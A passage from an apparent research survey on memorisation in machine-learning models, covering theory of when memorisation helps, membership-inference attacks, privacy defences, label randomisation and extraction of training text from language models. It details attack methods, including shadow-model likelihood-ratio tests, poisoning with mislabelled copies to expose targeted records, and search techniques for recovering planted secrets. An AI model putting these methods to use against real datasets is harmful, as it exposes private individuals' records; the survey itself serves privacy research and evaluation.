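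Removing the training photos in such pairs from CIFAR-100 and retraining lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test photos in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the photos. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, and a model in real use would not usually receive a near-copy of a training photo. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes. Near-duplicates within the training set can also make scores based on removing one example understate how much a model has stored about repeated examples, because removing one copy changes little while the others remain. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that the effect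 of a training record on the model's performance on that same record was 0.495 for records with near-duplicates and 1.410 for unique ones.

A more direct test is to keep all the examples and discourage memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* tested a penalty that does this, with mixed results. The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it for two types of network on CIFAR-100, which has fewer photos per class. It also stopped helping when the researchers trained on small portions of ImageNet. In a version of ImageNet where some classes had few photos, the network trained with the penalty could no longer recognise those classes. When the researchers added wrong labels, the penalty improved accuracy substantially.

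This pattern fits the theory well, as memorising helped where examples were scarce and hurt where labels were wrong. But the gain on full ImageNet suggests networks memorise more than they need to. The test was imperfect, because penalising the last layer moved some memorisation into earlier layers.

### Larger classifiers and distillation

If memorising were the main route to accuracy, we might expect larger, more accurate models to memorise more. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated memorisation scores for networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose as depth increased from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly up to 110 layers. At 20 layers, accuracy on the training photos was already close to 100%, while accuracy on photos left out of training kept improving with more layers, so the gap between the two narrowed.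 On ImageNet, where the networks never fitted all their training data, the average score kept rising with size.

As networks grew, more photos had memorisation scores near zero and more had scores near one, a split that the average does not show. On CIFAR-100, the scores of 17.5% of training photos rose steadily with network size, and these photos were often ambiguous or mislabelled. Larger networks therefore learned to predict many photos without memorising them, but memorised some of the ambiguous or mislabelled ones more strongly.

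Lukasik and colleagues also studied distillation, which trains a small "student" network to match the outputs of a large "teacher" instead of the original labels. Distillation reduced memorisation and improved test accuracy. Of the photos that a 32-layer student memorised less after distillation, 97% were ones that larger networks tend to memorise more. Much of the memorisation in ordinary training therefore seems unnecessary. However, the teacher had trained on the same photos and labels, so the student may have benefited indirectly from what the teacher memorised.

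### Can memorising errors be harmless?

Feldman's theory explains why a model may need to memorise. Researchers who study benign overfitting try to explain how a model can fit wrong labels and still predict well. Overfitting is benign if a model fits all its noisy training labels and its error on new data still approaches the lowest possible level as the training set grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) proved that this can happen in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, but only under tight restrictions on how the inputs vary.

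Deep networks usually do worse than this. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, distinguish benign overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, where a classifier ends up no better than guessing, and tempered overfitting, where its error settles between the best possible level and guessing. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training photo, is a simple example of tempered overfitting. If a random 10% of labels are wrong in an otherwise easy task with two classes, about 10% of new photos get a wrong label, however many training photos there are.

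Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until it fitted all its labels, including the wrong ones. Its test error increased with the noise rate, and more training data did not remove this effect. When training stopped early, before the network memorised the wrong labels, its error came close to the lowest possible. *Deep lifts* (2026) supports this with an error bound for networks that fit corrupted labels. The bound has a floor that rises in proportion to the share of corrupted labels.

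Proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks often require inputs with an enormous number of dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites one for two-layer networks that requires at least about *n*² log *n* dimensions, where *n* is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, a training set of 50,000 photos would require about 27 billion numbers per photo, whereas a CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072. Results for inputs that follow a bell curve can also differ sharply from results for other inputs, even in linear regression, according to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026).

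Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, explains the difference between harmless and harmful cases by separating what a model stores from what affects its predictions on new inputs. He proved that every model that fits all its labels stores the same number of bits of label noise. In one task with 4,096 training examples and an average noise rate of 15%, that number was about 2,400. Five types of model fitted 99.9% of the labels. The nearest-neighbour rule had an error 12.5 percentage points above the minimum, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 0.5 points above it. In the forest, a single wrong label rarely changed the prediction for a new input.

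The best of the five was a model that Nikolaou designed for the purpose. It looks up the stored label for any input it has seen before, and otherwise takes a majority vote among similar training examples. Its error was 0.1 points above the minimum, but deleting the stored labels would not have made it worse on new inputs. Benign overfitting therefore shows that memorising errors can be harmless, which is a weaker claim than Feldman's. Feldman also points out that other methods do equally well on the problems in this literature without fitting every label.

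Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), however, proved in *Memorize to Generalize* that fitting noise can be necessary even without rare subgroups, in linear regression models with more weights than training examples. With twice as many weights as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the best predictions require an average squared training error of no more than about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. A looser fit would absorb less noise but also lose some of the real pattern. They measured memorisation by training error alone, and the result is strongest when there is little noise.

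### Memorising irrelevant detail

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that for some tasks a model must store most of the content of its lone examples, not just their labels.

In one of their tasks, each example is a long string of zeros and ones. Every subgroup has fixed values at a few positions, and the rest are random. With many examples from a subgroup, an algorithm can identify the positions that always agree and discard the others. With one example, it cannot distinguish fixed positions from random ones, so it has to store the values at nearly all of them to recognise the next member. Similarly, a model with only one photo of a hairless cat, taken on a green sofa, cannot determine from that photo that the sofa is irrelevant. The researchers trained simple classifiers on artificial data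 of this kind and reconstructed the lone examples from the classifiers' outputs, recovering over 97% of the bits on average.

The proof covers any training algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy, but it assumes that subgroups are independent, which is a considerable simplification for photos or text. It also shows only that the information is in the model, not whether an attacker could extract it from a realistic model.

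More data reduces the need to store such detail. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied how the minimum amount of memorisation changes with the number of examples per subgroup. For subgroups shaped like bell curves in *d* dimensions, it falls roughly as *d*/*n*, where *n* is now the number of examples from that subgroup, so having ten examples instead of one cuts the minimum to about a tenth. For the task with fixed and random positions, each further example cuts the minimum to about a quarter of its previous value.

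### Rarity or noise?

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise existing research for treating rare examples and errors as one problem. A rough calculation suggests that, in a carefully labelled dataset, errors account for much less memorisation than correctly labelled examples do. Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 network had a test accuracy of 76%. If its training accuracy was close to 100%, its average memorisation score was about 0.24. Even if 5% of the labels were wrong and the network had memorised all of them completely, those errors would directly contribute only 0.05, or about a fifth of the total. The rest would come from correctly labelled photos that the network could not predict from the other training data.

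In worse data, noise can easily account for most of the memorisation. If 40% of the labels were wrong and the network fitted them all, they could contribute almost 0.40. The network could avoid most of that memorisation in subgroups with enough correct labels to reveal the errors, and doing so would usually improve accuracy.

Among examples unlike any others in the training data, a method that suppresses label errors will also suppress some useful rare cases. Feldman and Zhang conclude that limits on memorisation, including those in private training, reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples. Collecting more examples from those groups would help with both problems, because a model could then compare a doubtful label with similar cases and would need to store less about each example.

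## Are mislabelled records easier to expose?

Mislabelled records are usually easier to expose, because a classifier that has memorised a wrong label gives that label a high probability, while a classifier trained without the record gives it a low one. Membership inference relies on such differences. The standard way to measure them is the likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021.

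### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simpler loss-based attack uses one cut-off for all records, but a clear photo of a cat has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack avoids this problem by comparing the same record's loss across different models.

The attacker first trains a set of comparison models, usually called shadow models, on data similar to the target model's. Half of them train on the record in question and half do not. For each model, the attacker takes the probability *p* of the record's label and converts it to a score, *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean μ and a standard deviation σ are enough to describe them. Finally, the attacker computes the score for the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

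$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A ratio well above 1 means the score is more typical of models that trained on the record. The attacker flags the record as a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more members. As in Feldman and Zhang's estimates of memorisation, each model can train on a random half of the data, so the attacker can reuse the same models for every record.

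The table applies the formula to two photos, with invented probabilities and a standard deviation of 1.5 for all the scores.

| | Ordinary cat, labelled "cat" | Mislabelled cat, labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Typical probability of the label if the model trained on the photo | 99.9% | 95% |
| Typical probability if it did not | 99.8% | 1% |
| Probability from the target model | 99.9% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | about 25,000 |

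The attacker learns almost nothing about whether the ordinary cat was in the training data, but can be practically certain that the mislabelled one was. A single cut-off on the loss would rate the ordinary cat as the more likely member, because the target model is more confident about it.

The calculation assumes the attacker knows the recorded label is "dog". Someone who has the photo but doesn't know about the error could try all ten labels, though each extra try adds another chance of a false alarm.

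### Which records are most exposed?

Exposure varies widely between records in the same dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr) used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure how often the attack identifies each photo. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of the photos in a model's training set on average, but it identified the most exposed photo in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed photos included people labelled "truck", but also correctly labelled oddities such as a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings.

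Few researchers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the risk to the most exposed record with fewer. They gave each of 500 randomly chosen photos a random wrong label and used these photos as canaries. With only 64 models, the attack's success on the canaries closely matched its success on the most exposed natural photo. The 500 most exposed natural photos would have been a poor substitute, because exposure drops quickly down the ranking and the attack identified only 63% of them.

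Random relabelling produces crude errors, such as a frog labelled "truck". Human errors more often involve unclear photos and similar classes, so a model may give the wrong label some probability even if it never trained on the photo. Such errors should stand out less, so the canaries are better seen as a worst case than as typical labelling mistakes.

Difficulty also affects exposure in general. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, tracked the exposure of individual images throughout training and found that hard-to-learn ones were the most vulnerable. The images that would end up highly exposed were largely determined early in training. This may seem odd, because networks usually memorise wrong labels late. One possible explanation is that a record is recognisably difficult long before the network fits its label.

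### Five defences that looked safe

Researchers have proposed many defences meant to hide membership without the accuracy loss that differential privacy usually causes. Aerni and colleagues tested five of them on CIFAR-10 and compared them with DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on training and adds random noise. They tuned the adjustable defences for the best privacy they could get while keeping test accuracy at or above 88%. The table shows how many members the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, first for ordinary photos with the standard attack, then for canaries with an attack adapted to the defence. Self-supervised learning appears twice because the researchers tested two versions.

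| Defence | How it works | Ordinary photos | Canaries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Discourages confident predictions and scrambles the reported probabilities | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling below a set level | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Trains the final model on answers from models that did not see the photo | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
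| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns image features without labels, then adds a simple classifier | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | As above | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | Limits each example's effect and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | As above, with weaker protection | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
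| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | As above, with still weaker protection | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| None | Standard training | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The standard evaluation underestimated the five defences' leakage by a factor of 7 to 56. It also ranked them badly. Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five on ordinary photos but came second to last on the canaries. Its final model never trains on an original photo or a human label, yet it revealed which mislabelled photos the first model had memorised.

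Part of the difference came from better attacks. HAMP scrambles the probabilities but does not change the predicted class, so the researchers used an attack that needs only the predicted class. This attack checks whether the model still gives the recorded label when the photo is flipped or shifted by a few pixels.

Ordinary mislabelled photos were the best canaries for HAMP, RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, but not for the other two. In SELENA, the final model learns about each photo only from models that did not train on it. This hides a mislabelled photo fairly well if nothing else in the training data resembles it, and the attack identified 13.8% of such photos. If the data also contain a near-copy, the models that teach the final model about the near-copy may have trained on the mislabelled original and can pass on its wrong label. The attack identified 52.7% of the mislabelled photos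 when near-copies were present about half the time, and 99.7% when they were always present.

Self-supervised learning hardly memorised wrong labels. The final classifiers gave the recorded label for only 1.3% of the mislabelled canaries, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The most exposed records were unusual images, which the researchers took from ImageNet. A mislabelled record is therefore easy to expose only if the training method fits its label.

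DP-SGD protected records better than all five defences at similar accuracy, even though the researchers added so little noise that its mathematical guarantee was meaningless. Differential privacy expresses this guarantee as a number called ε, where values around 1 are strong. The medium-accuracy version had an ε above 3,000, and the high-accuracy version had one above 100 million. The table therefore shows protection only against the attacks the researchers used, and a better attack could reveal more.

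DP-SGD's advantage also disappeared at higher accuracy. When the researchers raised its accuracy to 91.8%, the attack identified 63.2% of the canaries, more than it did for SELENA at 92.9% accuracy. A possible reason, based on Feldman's theory, is that the last few points of accuracy may depend on memorising rare examples. The comparison uses one dataset, so the exact ranking might not hold on others.

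### Does noise expose correctly labelled records too?

The canaries made up only 1% of the training data. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave random wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-100 training photos. They then trained a ResNet-18 network and ran a range of attacks on an even mix of members and non-members. The accuracy of the likelihood-ratio attack rose from 74.2% to 78.9%. A simpler attack, which compares the model's confidence with a separate cut-off for each class, rose from 81.9% to 87.4%. The attacks generally became more accurate as the share of wrong labels increased from 1% to 50%.

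However, confident identification barely changed. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 2.5% of members with clean labels and 3.3% with noisy ones. RMIA, a newer attack based on the same idea, identified 9.4% with clean labels and 7.2% with noisy ones. This is hard to reconcile with the canary results, because if nearly every mislabelled photo were identifiable, the attack should have found about 10% of members from those photos alone.

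The likely reason is that the benchmark used a weak version of the likelihood-ratio attack. For attacks that needed comparison models, the researchers trained only five, on data that did not overlap with the target model's. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) used 127 comparison models, about half of which had trained on the photo being tested. Its attack identified 22% of members on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about average leakage than about the most exposed records.

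Chen and colleagues did not report results for mislabelled and correctly labelled photos separately, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 37.6 to 50.5 points, so by Feldman's equality the average memorisation score rose from about 0.38 to about 0.50. Even if every mislabelled photo had the maximum score of 1, they would contribute only 0.10 to the average, and the other 90% would have to average about 0.45. This assumes that the test labels contain the same noise; if they were clean, that average would be about 0.50. The network therefore relied more on memorisation for correctly labelled photos too, probably because the noise made it worse at predicting unseen photos.

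Noise may also have an effect of its own, beyond widening the gap. In a useful comparison from the benchmark, the researchers replaced the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader ones.

| Training labels | Gap between training and test accuracy | Likelihood-ratio attack | Confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 broad classes | 25.4 points | 67.6% | 74.6% |
| 100 classes | 37.6 points | 74.2% | 81.9% |
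| 100 classes, 10% wrong | 50.5 points | 78.9% | 87.4% |

Adding noise and moving to narrower classes widen the gap by about the same amount. The noise raised attack accuracy by about 5 points, slightly less than the 7 points from the narrower classes. The comparison is rough, because a model with more classes also gives an attacker more information. Still, it suggests that the wider gap can account for the whole rise in average leakage. The average is a poor guide to an individual mislabelled record, whose exposure comes from the conflict between its label and the pattern in the other data.

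### Deliberate mislabelling

If a wrong label makes a record easier to expose, an attacker might add wrong labels to the training data. This form of data poisoning can target somebody else's correctly labelled record. Tramèr and colleagues explain the principle with a classifier that gives a new photo the majority label of its five most similar training photos.

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a certain cat photo is in the training data. The attacker adds four exact copies of it, two labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", and a fifth, very slightly altered copy labelled "dog". If the original is in the data, the five closest matches are the original and the four exact copies, and "cat" wins by three votes to two. If the original is missing, the altered copy takes its place and "dog" wins by three to two. The attacker can therefore tell from the classifier's answer whether the original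 is in the data.

Conflicting labels have a similar effect on neural networks, even though these networks don't count votes. Tramèr and colleagues added mislabelled copies of chosen photos to CIFAR-10. Adding eight copies of a photo, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the share of targeted members that the likelihood-ratio attack identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The false-positive rate needed to identify half of the members fell from 24% to 0.05%.

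One of their examples is a photo of a ship. Without poisoning, models gave the label "ship" a probability of at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on the photo. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, the probability was at most 2.4% for models that had not trained on the original and up to 28.5% for models that had. The copies teach the model that the photo is not a ship, so it has to memorise the correctly labelled original as an exception.

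Poisoning had the largest effect on records that had been safe. Among the 5% of photos that were hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. The attack already detected 73% of the photos in the easiest 5%, and poisoning made little difference there. A person whose record looks ordinary is therefore protected only as long as nobody adds conflicting records to the data.

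The same experiments provide more direct evidence about other people's records. The researchers targeted 250 photos at once, adding as many as 4,000 mislabelled copies to each training set. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but the other photos were no easier to identify than before. Wrong labels therefore don't automatically expose everyone else. In these experiments, only copies of the 250 targets were mislabelled, so most other photos had no mislabelled lookalike.

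Errors spread across a whole class expose correctly labelled records. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Shen and colleagues, the attacker added up to 1,000 relabelled aeroplane photos to 10,000 clean training photos. The chance that a simple attack would rank a random aeroplane photo from the training data above one from outside it rose from 69% to 93%. Tramèr and colleagues found a weaker effect when half of the training data came from an attacker who gave every photo the same label. The share of the other party's photos that the attack identified rose from 9% to 16% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This could matter if two hospitals train a model together. Even if they use cryptography to keep their records secret from each other, the finished model can still leak information about them.

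In text, the next word is the label, so mislabelling has an equivalent there. Tramèr and colleagues planted random six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models. An attacker who controlled the text before the number and poisoned the data with conflicting continuations needed a median of 230 guesses to find the number, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

Limiting the influence of each example should help, since the attack depends on one record having a large effect. When the researchers capped the loss of each example, targeted poisoning was much less effective, but the ordinary attack still worked. A much stricter cap reduced the ordinary attack almost to chance, but also lowered test accuracy from 91% to 87%. Under that cap, poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

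### Randomising labels to protect them

Wrong labels can also protect people. Suppose that a clinic wants to train a classifier on its patients' records and that the sensitive part is the label, which states whether the patient has a certain disease. With randomised response, a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive questions, the clinic changes some of the labels at random before training. With *K* classes, it keeps each true label with probability

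$$P(\text{keep})=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other labels, chosen at random. Whatever label ends up in the data, it is at most *e*^ε times as likely for one true label as for another. A smaller ε means more noise and better protection.

With two classes and *e*^ε = 3, the clinic keeps three quarters of the labels and flips the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. On average, 75 of them keep the label "disease", and 225 of the 900 healthy patients receive it by chance. An attacker who extracts the label "disease" for one patient therefore learns only that the patient has a 25% chance of having the disease, up from 10%. This limit holds even if the model memorises every label, because it was trained only on the randomised labels. The guarantee is called label differential privacy.

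The same noise gives less protection when there are more classes. If the clinic kept three quarters of its labels in a task with 100 classes, *e*^ε would be 297 instead of 3, because each particular wrong label would be very unlikely. Noise also reduces accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, test accuracy fell from 62% with clean labels to 14% when half of them were wrong. That much noise gives an *e*^ε of about 99, which is still weak protection. A training method that accounts for the known noise rate should lose less accuracy than the standard training they used.

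Randomised response leaves other information exposed. A model that learns the general pattern despite the noise may still predict a patient's disease from their age and symptoms. It could do this even if the patient's record had never been in the data, so hiding one person's label cannot prevent it. These patterns can reveal more than an attack on the model. Tramèr and colleagues tried to infer people's gender from a model that predicts income. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than predicting gender from the other details in the record.

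Randomised response also doesn't hide membership. In the tests of self-supervised learning described above, the attack identified 41% or 65% of the unusual images, depending on the version, even though neither the attack nor the part of the model it targeted used any labels. Flipping labels could even make membership easier to detect. If the clinic randomly labels a healthy patient "disease", a model that confidently repeats the wrong label reveals that the patient's record was in the data. If being a patient of the clinic is itself sensitive, randomising the labels doesn't protect that information.

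Softening the labels instead of randomising them gives no such guarantee and can make membership attacks more accurate. Label smoothing trains a model to give the recorded label a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, tested it as a defence on CIFAR-10. The chance that an attack would rank a random member above a random non-member rose from 60% to 67%.

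### Is membership inference a realistic threat?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that developers who defend against it often give up accuracy for nothing. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set four conditions for an attack to count as effective:

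- The target model's training accuracy must be no more than 10 points above its test accuracy.
- Its test accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result.
- At least 95% of the records that the attack flags must be members, assuming that 10% of all candidates are.
- The attack must be affordable, which rules out training several comparison models.

No attack met all four criteria. The accuracy gap exceeded 10 points in 27 of the 37 combinations for which it could be calculated. Only 12 of 50 combinations used a model with competitive accuracy, and only 16 of all 61 were reliable enough. Eight of the 13 attacks required too many resources.

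The third condition reflects Rezaei and Liu's point that most candidates are non-members. If *q* is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flagged records that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{q\cdot\text{TPR}}{q\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-q)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. On a dataset of shopping records, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 4.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With *q* = 10%, its precision is 82%, so nearly one in five accusations would be wrong.

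A fifth condition concerns how much of the population the training data cover. If they cover only part of it, an attacker who finds a matching record can't be sure that it belongs to the target rather than to someone similar. If they cover everyone, the target is already known to be a member. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference can reveal a hidden attribute with certainty only when membership is already obvious.

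Their criticism is convincing for the average record, but the results for the most exposed records are very different. No direct reply to the review has settled the matter, so the evidence comes mainly from earlier work. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the attack identified nearly all the mislabelled canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By the formula above, its precision would be 99%. The model's accuracy gap was at most 6 points, and its test accuracy of 94.1% was less than half a point below the threshold for competitive models. The attack clearly failed only the condition on computation, because it used 63 comparison models.

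An attacker who can poison the data may not need comparison models. Tramèr and colleagues added 16 mislabelled copies of each target and identified 43% of the targeted members using a single cut-off for all photos. The false-positive rate was again 0.1%, which gives a precision of 98%. However, the attack requires adding records before training, which many outsiders can't do.

Jebreel and colleagues also object that attacks often flag different records when a developer retrains the model. That is a good reason to distrust a single result for a typical record, but not for the most exposed photo in CIFAR-10, which the attack identified in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

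Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer also co-authored some of the counter-evidence, a study by Khalil and colleagues of a CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy gap of only 8 points. A small average gap evidently does not protect every record, because simple attacks still did better than guessing. The members they identified most reliably were outliers, such as a cat behind a red net or a tiny bird in a large sky.

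The argument about incomplete data is weaker when records are detailed. Many people share an age and a postcode, but two people rarely have the same photo or full medical history. The argument also matters less when membership in the dataset is itself the secret, as with data from an addiction clinic. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership can violate privacy in such cases.

Their objection that the attacker's prior knowledge must be plausible applies more strongly to mislabelled records. The likelihood-ratio attack works best on such a record if the attacker already has it and knows its wrong label. An employee or someone with a leaked copy of the data might, but an outsider would rarely know that a hospital had recorded the wrong diagnosis. Tests with mislabelled canaries therefore measure what a well-informed attacker could learn, and probably overstate the danger from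 most other attackers.

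## How much of their training text do language models memorise and reveal?

Language models memorise only a small share of their training text, but that share can include most of a novel or a real credit card number. Estimates vary because researchers use different tests. Some test whether a model would output a passage within a realistic number of attempts. Those who test whether training on the passage made the model more likely to output it find much more memorisation.

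### Planted numbers and the exposure score

In *The Secret Sharer*, the 2018 work with the planted social security number, Carlini and colleagues also devised a score for how strongly a model has memorised a canary. They added the canary "The random number is 281265017" to their financial news and trained the same small model. They then computed the probability that the model gave to each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers and ranked them. The planted number came first, with a probability about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

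The score is called exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here |*R*| is the number of possible canaries, and the rank is the planted canary's position in the list. With a billion possibilities, the first term is 29.9, so a canary in first place scores 29.9 and one in 1,000th place scores 19.9. A canary in the middle of the list scores 1, which is typical if the model has learned nothing about it. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the possibilities in the model's order.

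A four-digit code can have an exposure score of at most 13.3, so scores for canaries of different lengths are not comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues value exposure because it can reveal a slight rise in a planted code's probability even if the model never outputs the code. Researchers still use the measure, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

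A high score does not mean that an ordinary user would see the number. After "The random number is", the small model's most probable next digit was 0, although the planted number starts with 2. Carlini and colleagues found the number with a search that follows many probable continuations at once. In tests on models with different exposures, this search always succeeded above a score of 33 and never below 31. (They estimated high scores from a fitted curve, so these can exceed the maximum of about 30.)

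The researchers also looked for real secrets in the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became public during a government investigation, and some contain credit card and social security numbers. The researchers trained a separate small model on the emails of each employee who had sent such a number. They recovered three of the ten numbers they tested, and all three had exposures of 32 or more.

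The results were more reassuring for Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The researchers planted canaries in its training data, more than a billion word sequences from users' emails. Even a canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the search to find it, and canaries that appeared only a few times had almost no exposure. A secret is therefore much safer in a huge dataset that the model trains on only briefly than in a few megabytes of text that it trains on many times.

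### How researchers measure extraction now

Later attacks recovered text that researchers had not planted in the training data. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, recount that early work on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, extracted hundreds of training passages word for word, some of them rare or sensitive. Follow-up work in 2022 found that models reproduce more of their training text when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the data, or the prompt is longer.

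Researchers now usually test for verbatim memorisation by prompting a model with 50 tokens from a training document and comparing its output with the next 50 (about 38 words). In the simplest version, the model produces one continuation by choosing the most probable token at every step, and only an exact match counts.

This version misses a lot. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, failed to reproduce in this way. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Under that kind of sampling, the model would produce the exact passage about 14% of the time. The probability of a whole ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so researchers can compute it without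 generating any text. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing the ending at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.14, twenty attempts give a 95% chance.

Exact matching also misses copies with trivial changes, such as a different space around a dash, so the researchers counted any ending within five token edits of the original. For the Gatsby passage, this raised the probability of a match from 14% to at least 72%. Nobody can check every variant, because changing just two of the 50 tokens gives more than a trillion possibilities. The researchers instead searched for the most probable variants and added up their probabilities. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 continuations, but it can miss variants, so the result is a minimum.

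The table shows the effect of these choices for OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

| What counts as extraction | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| The single most probable continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The matching endings have a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most generous measure is about four times the strictest. On articles written after the model's training, all the rates were close to zero.

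Model size and the choice of text matter even more. In Llama 2, the number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the version with 7 billion weights to 4,324 (about 39% of those tested) in the version with 70 billion. The novel is out of copyright and the model may have trained on several editions, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary web pages.

Most memorisation tests prompt a model with only the start of a passage, but deployed systems often place instructions or retrieved documents before it. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested the effect of context with 50,000 web passages and three open models. Longer passage openings, of up to 128 tokens, made the original ending more probable. The researchers counted an ending as extractable if its probability was above a threshold of about 1 in 9 million. Adding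 another document before the opening pushed some endings below this threshold and a smaller number above it. Endings well above the threshold nearly always stayed there, even if the added document was irrelevant. Because the threshold was so low, many of the endings that counted as extractable would rarely appear in practice.

### When does a match prove memorisation?

As the first section described, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that about a quarter of the apparent memorisation of ten-token endings was ordinary prediction. Their criticism also applies to longer passages and cleverer prompts. One earlier test counted a sentence as memorised if a shorter prompt could make the model output it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues repeated this test on Llama 2 13B and found such a prompt for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They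 also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, so passing the test is no evidence that the model had memorised the Gretzky line.

The researchers propose setting the threshold with text that cannot have been in the model's training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 similar passages from articles dated after that data. For each passage, they computed the probability that the model would produce the correct ending. To accept at most 1 false alarm in 1,000, they would use the fifth-highest probability among the later passages as the threshold. A training passage counts as memorised only if its probability is higher.

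This procedure reversed the ranking of short and long endings. In the simple test with one continuation, the model reproduced 7.5% of the ten-token endings from its training data but only 0.74% of the 50-token ones. However, it also often predicted ten-token endings it had not seen, so the threshold for these had to be very high. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and after subtracting the expected false alarms, the procedure detected memorisation for 2.6% of the 50-token endings and 1.1% of the ten-token ones.

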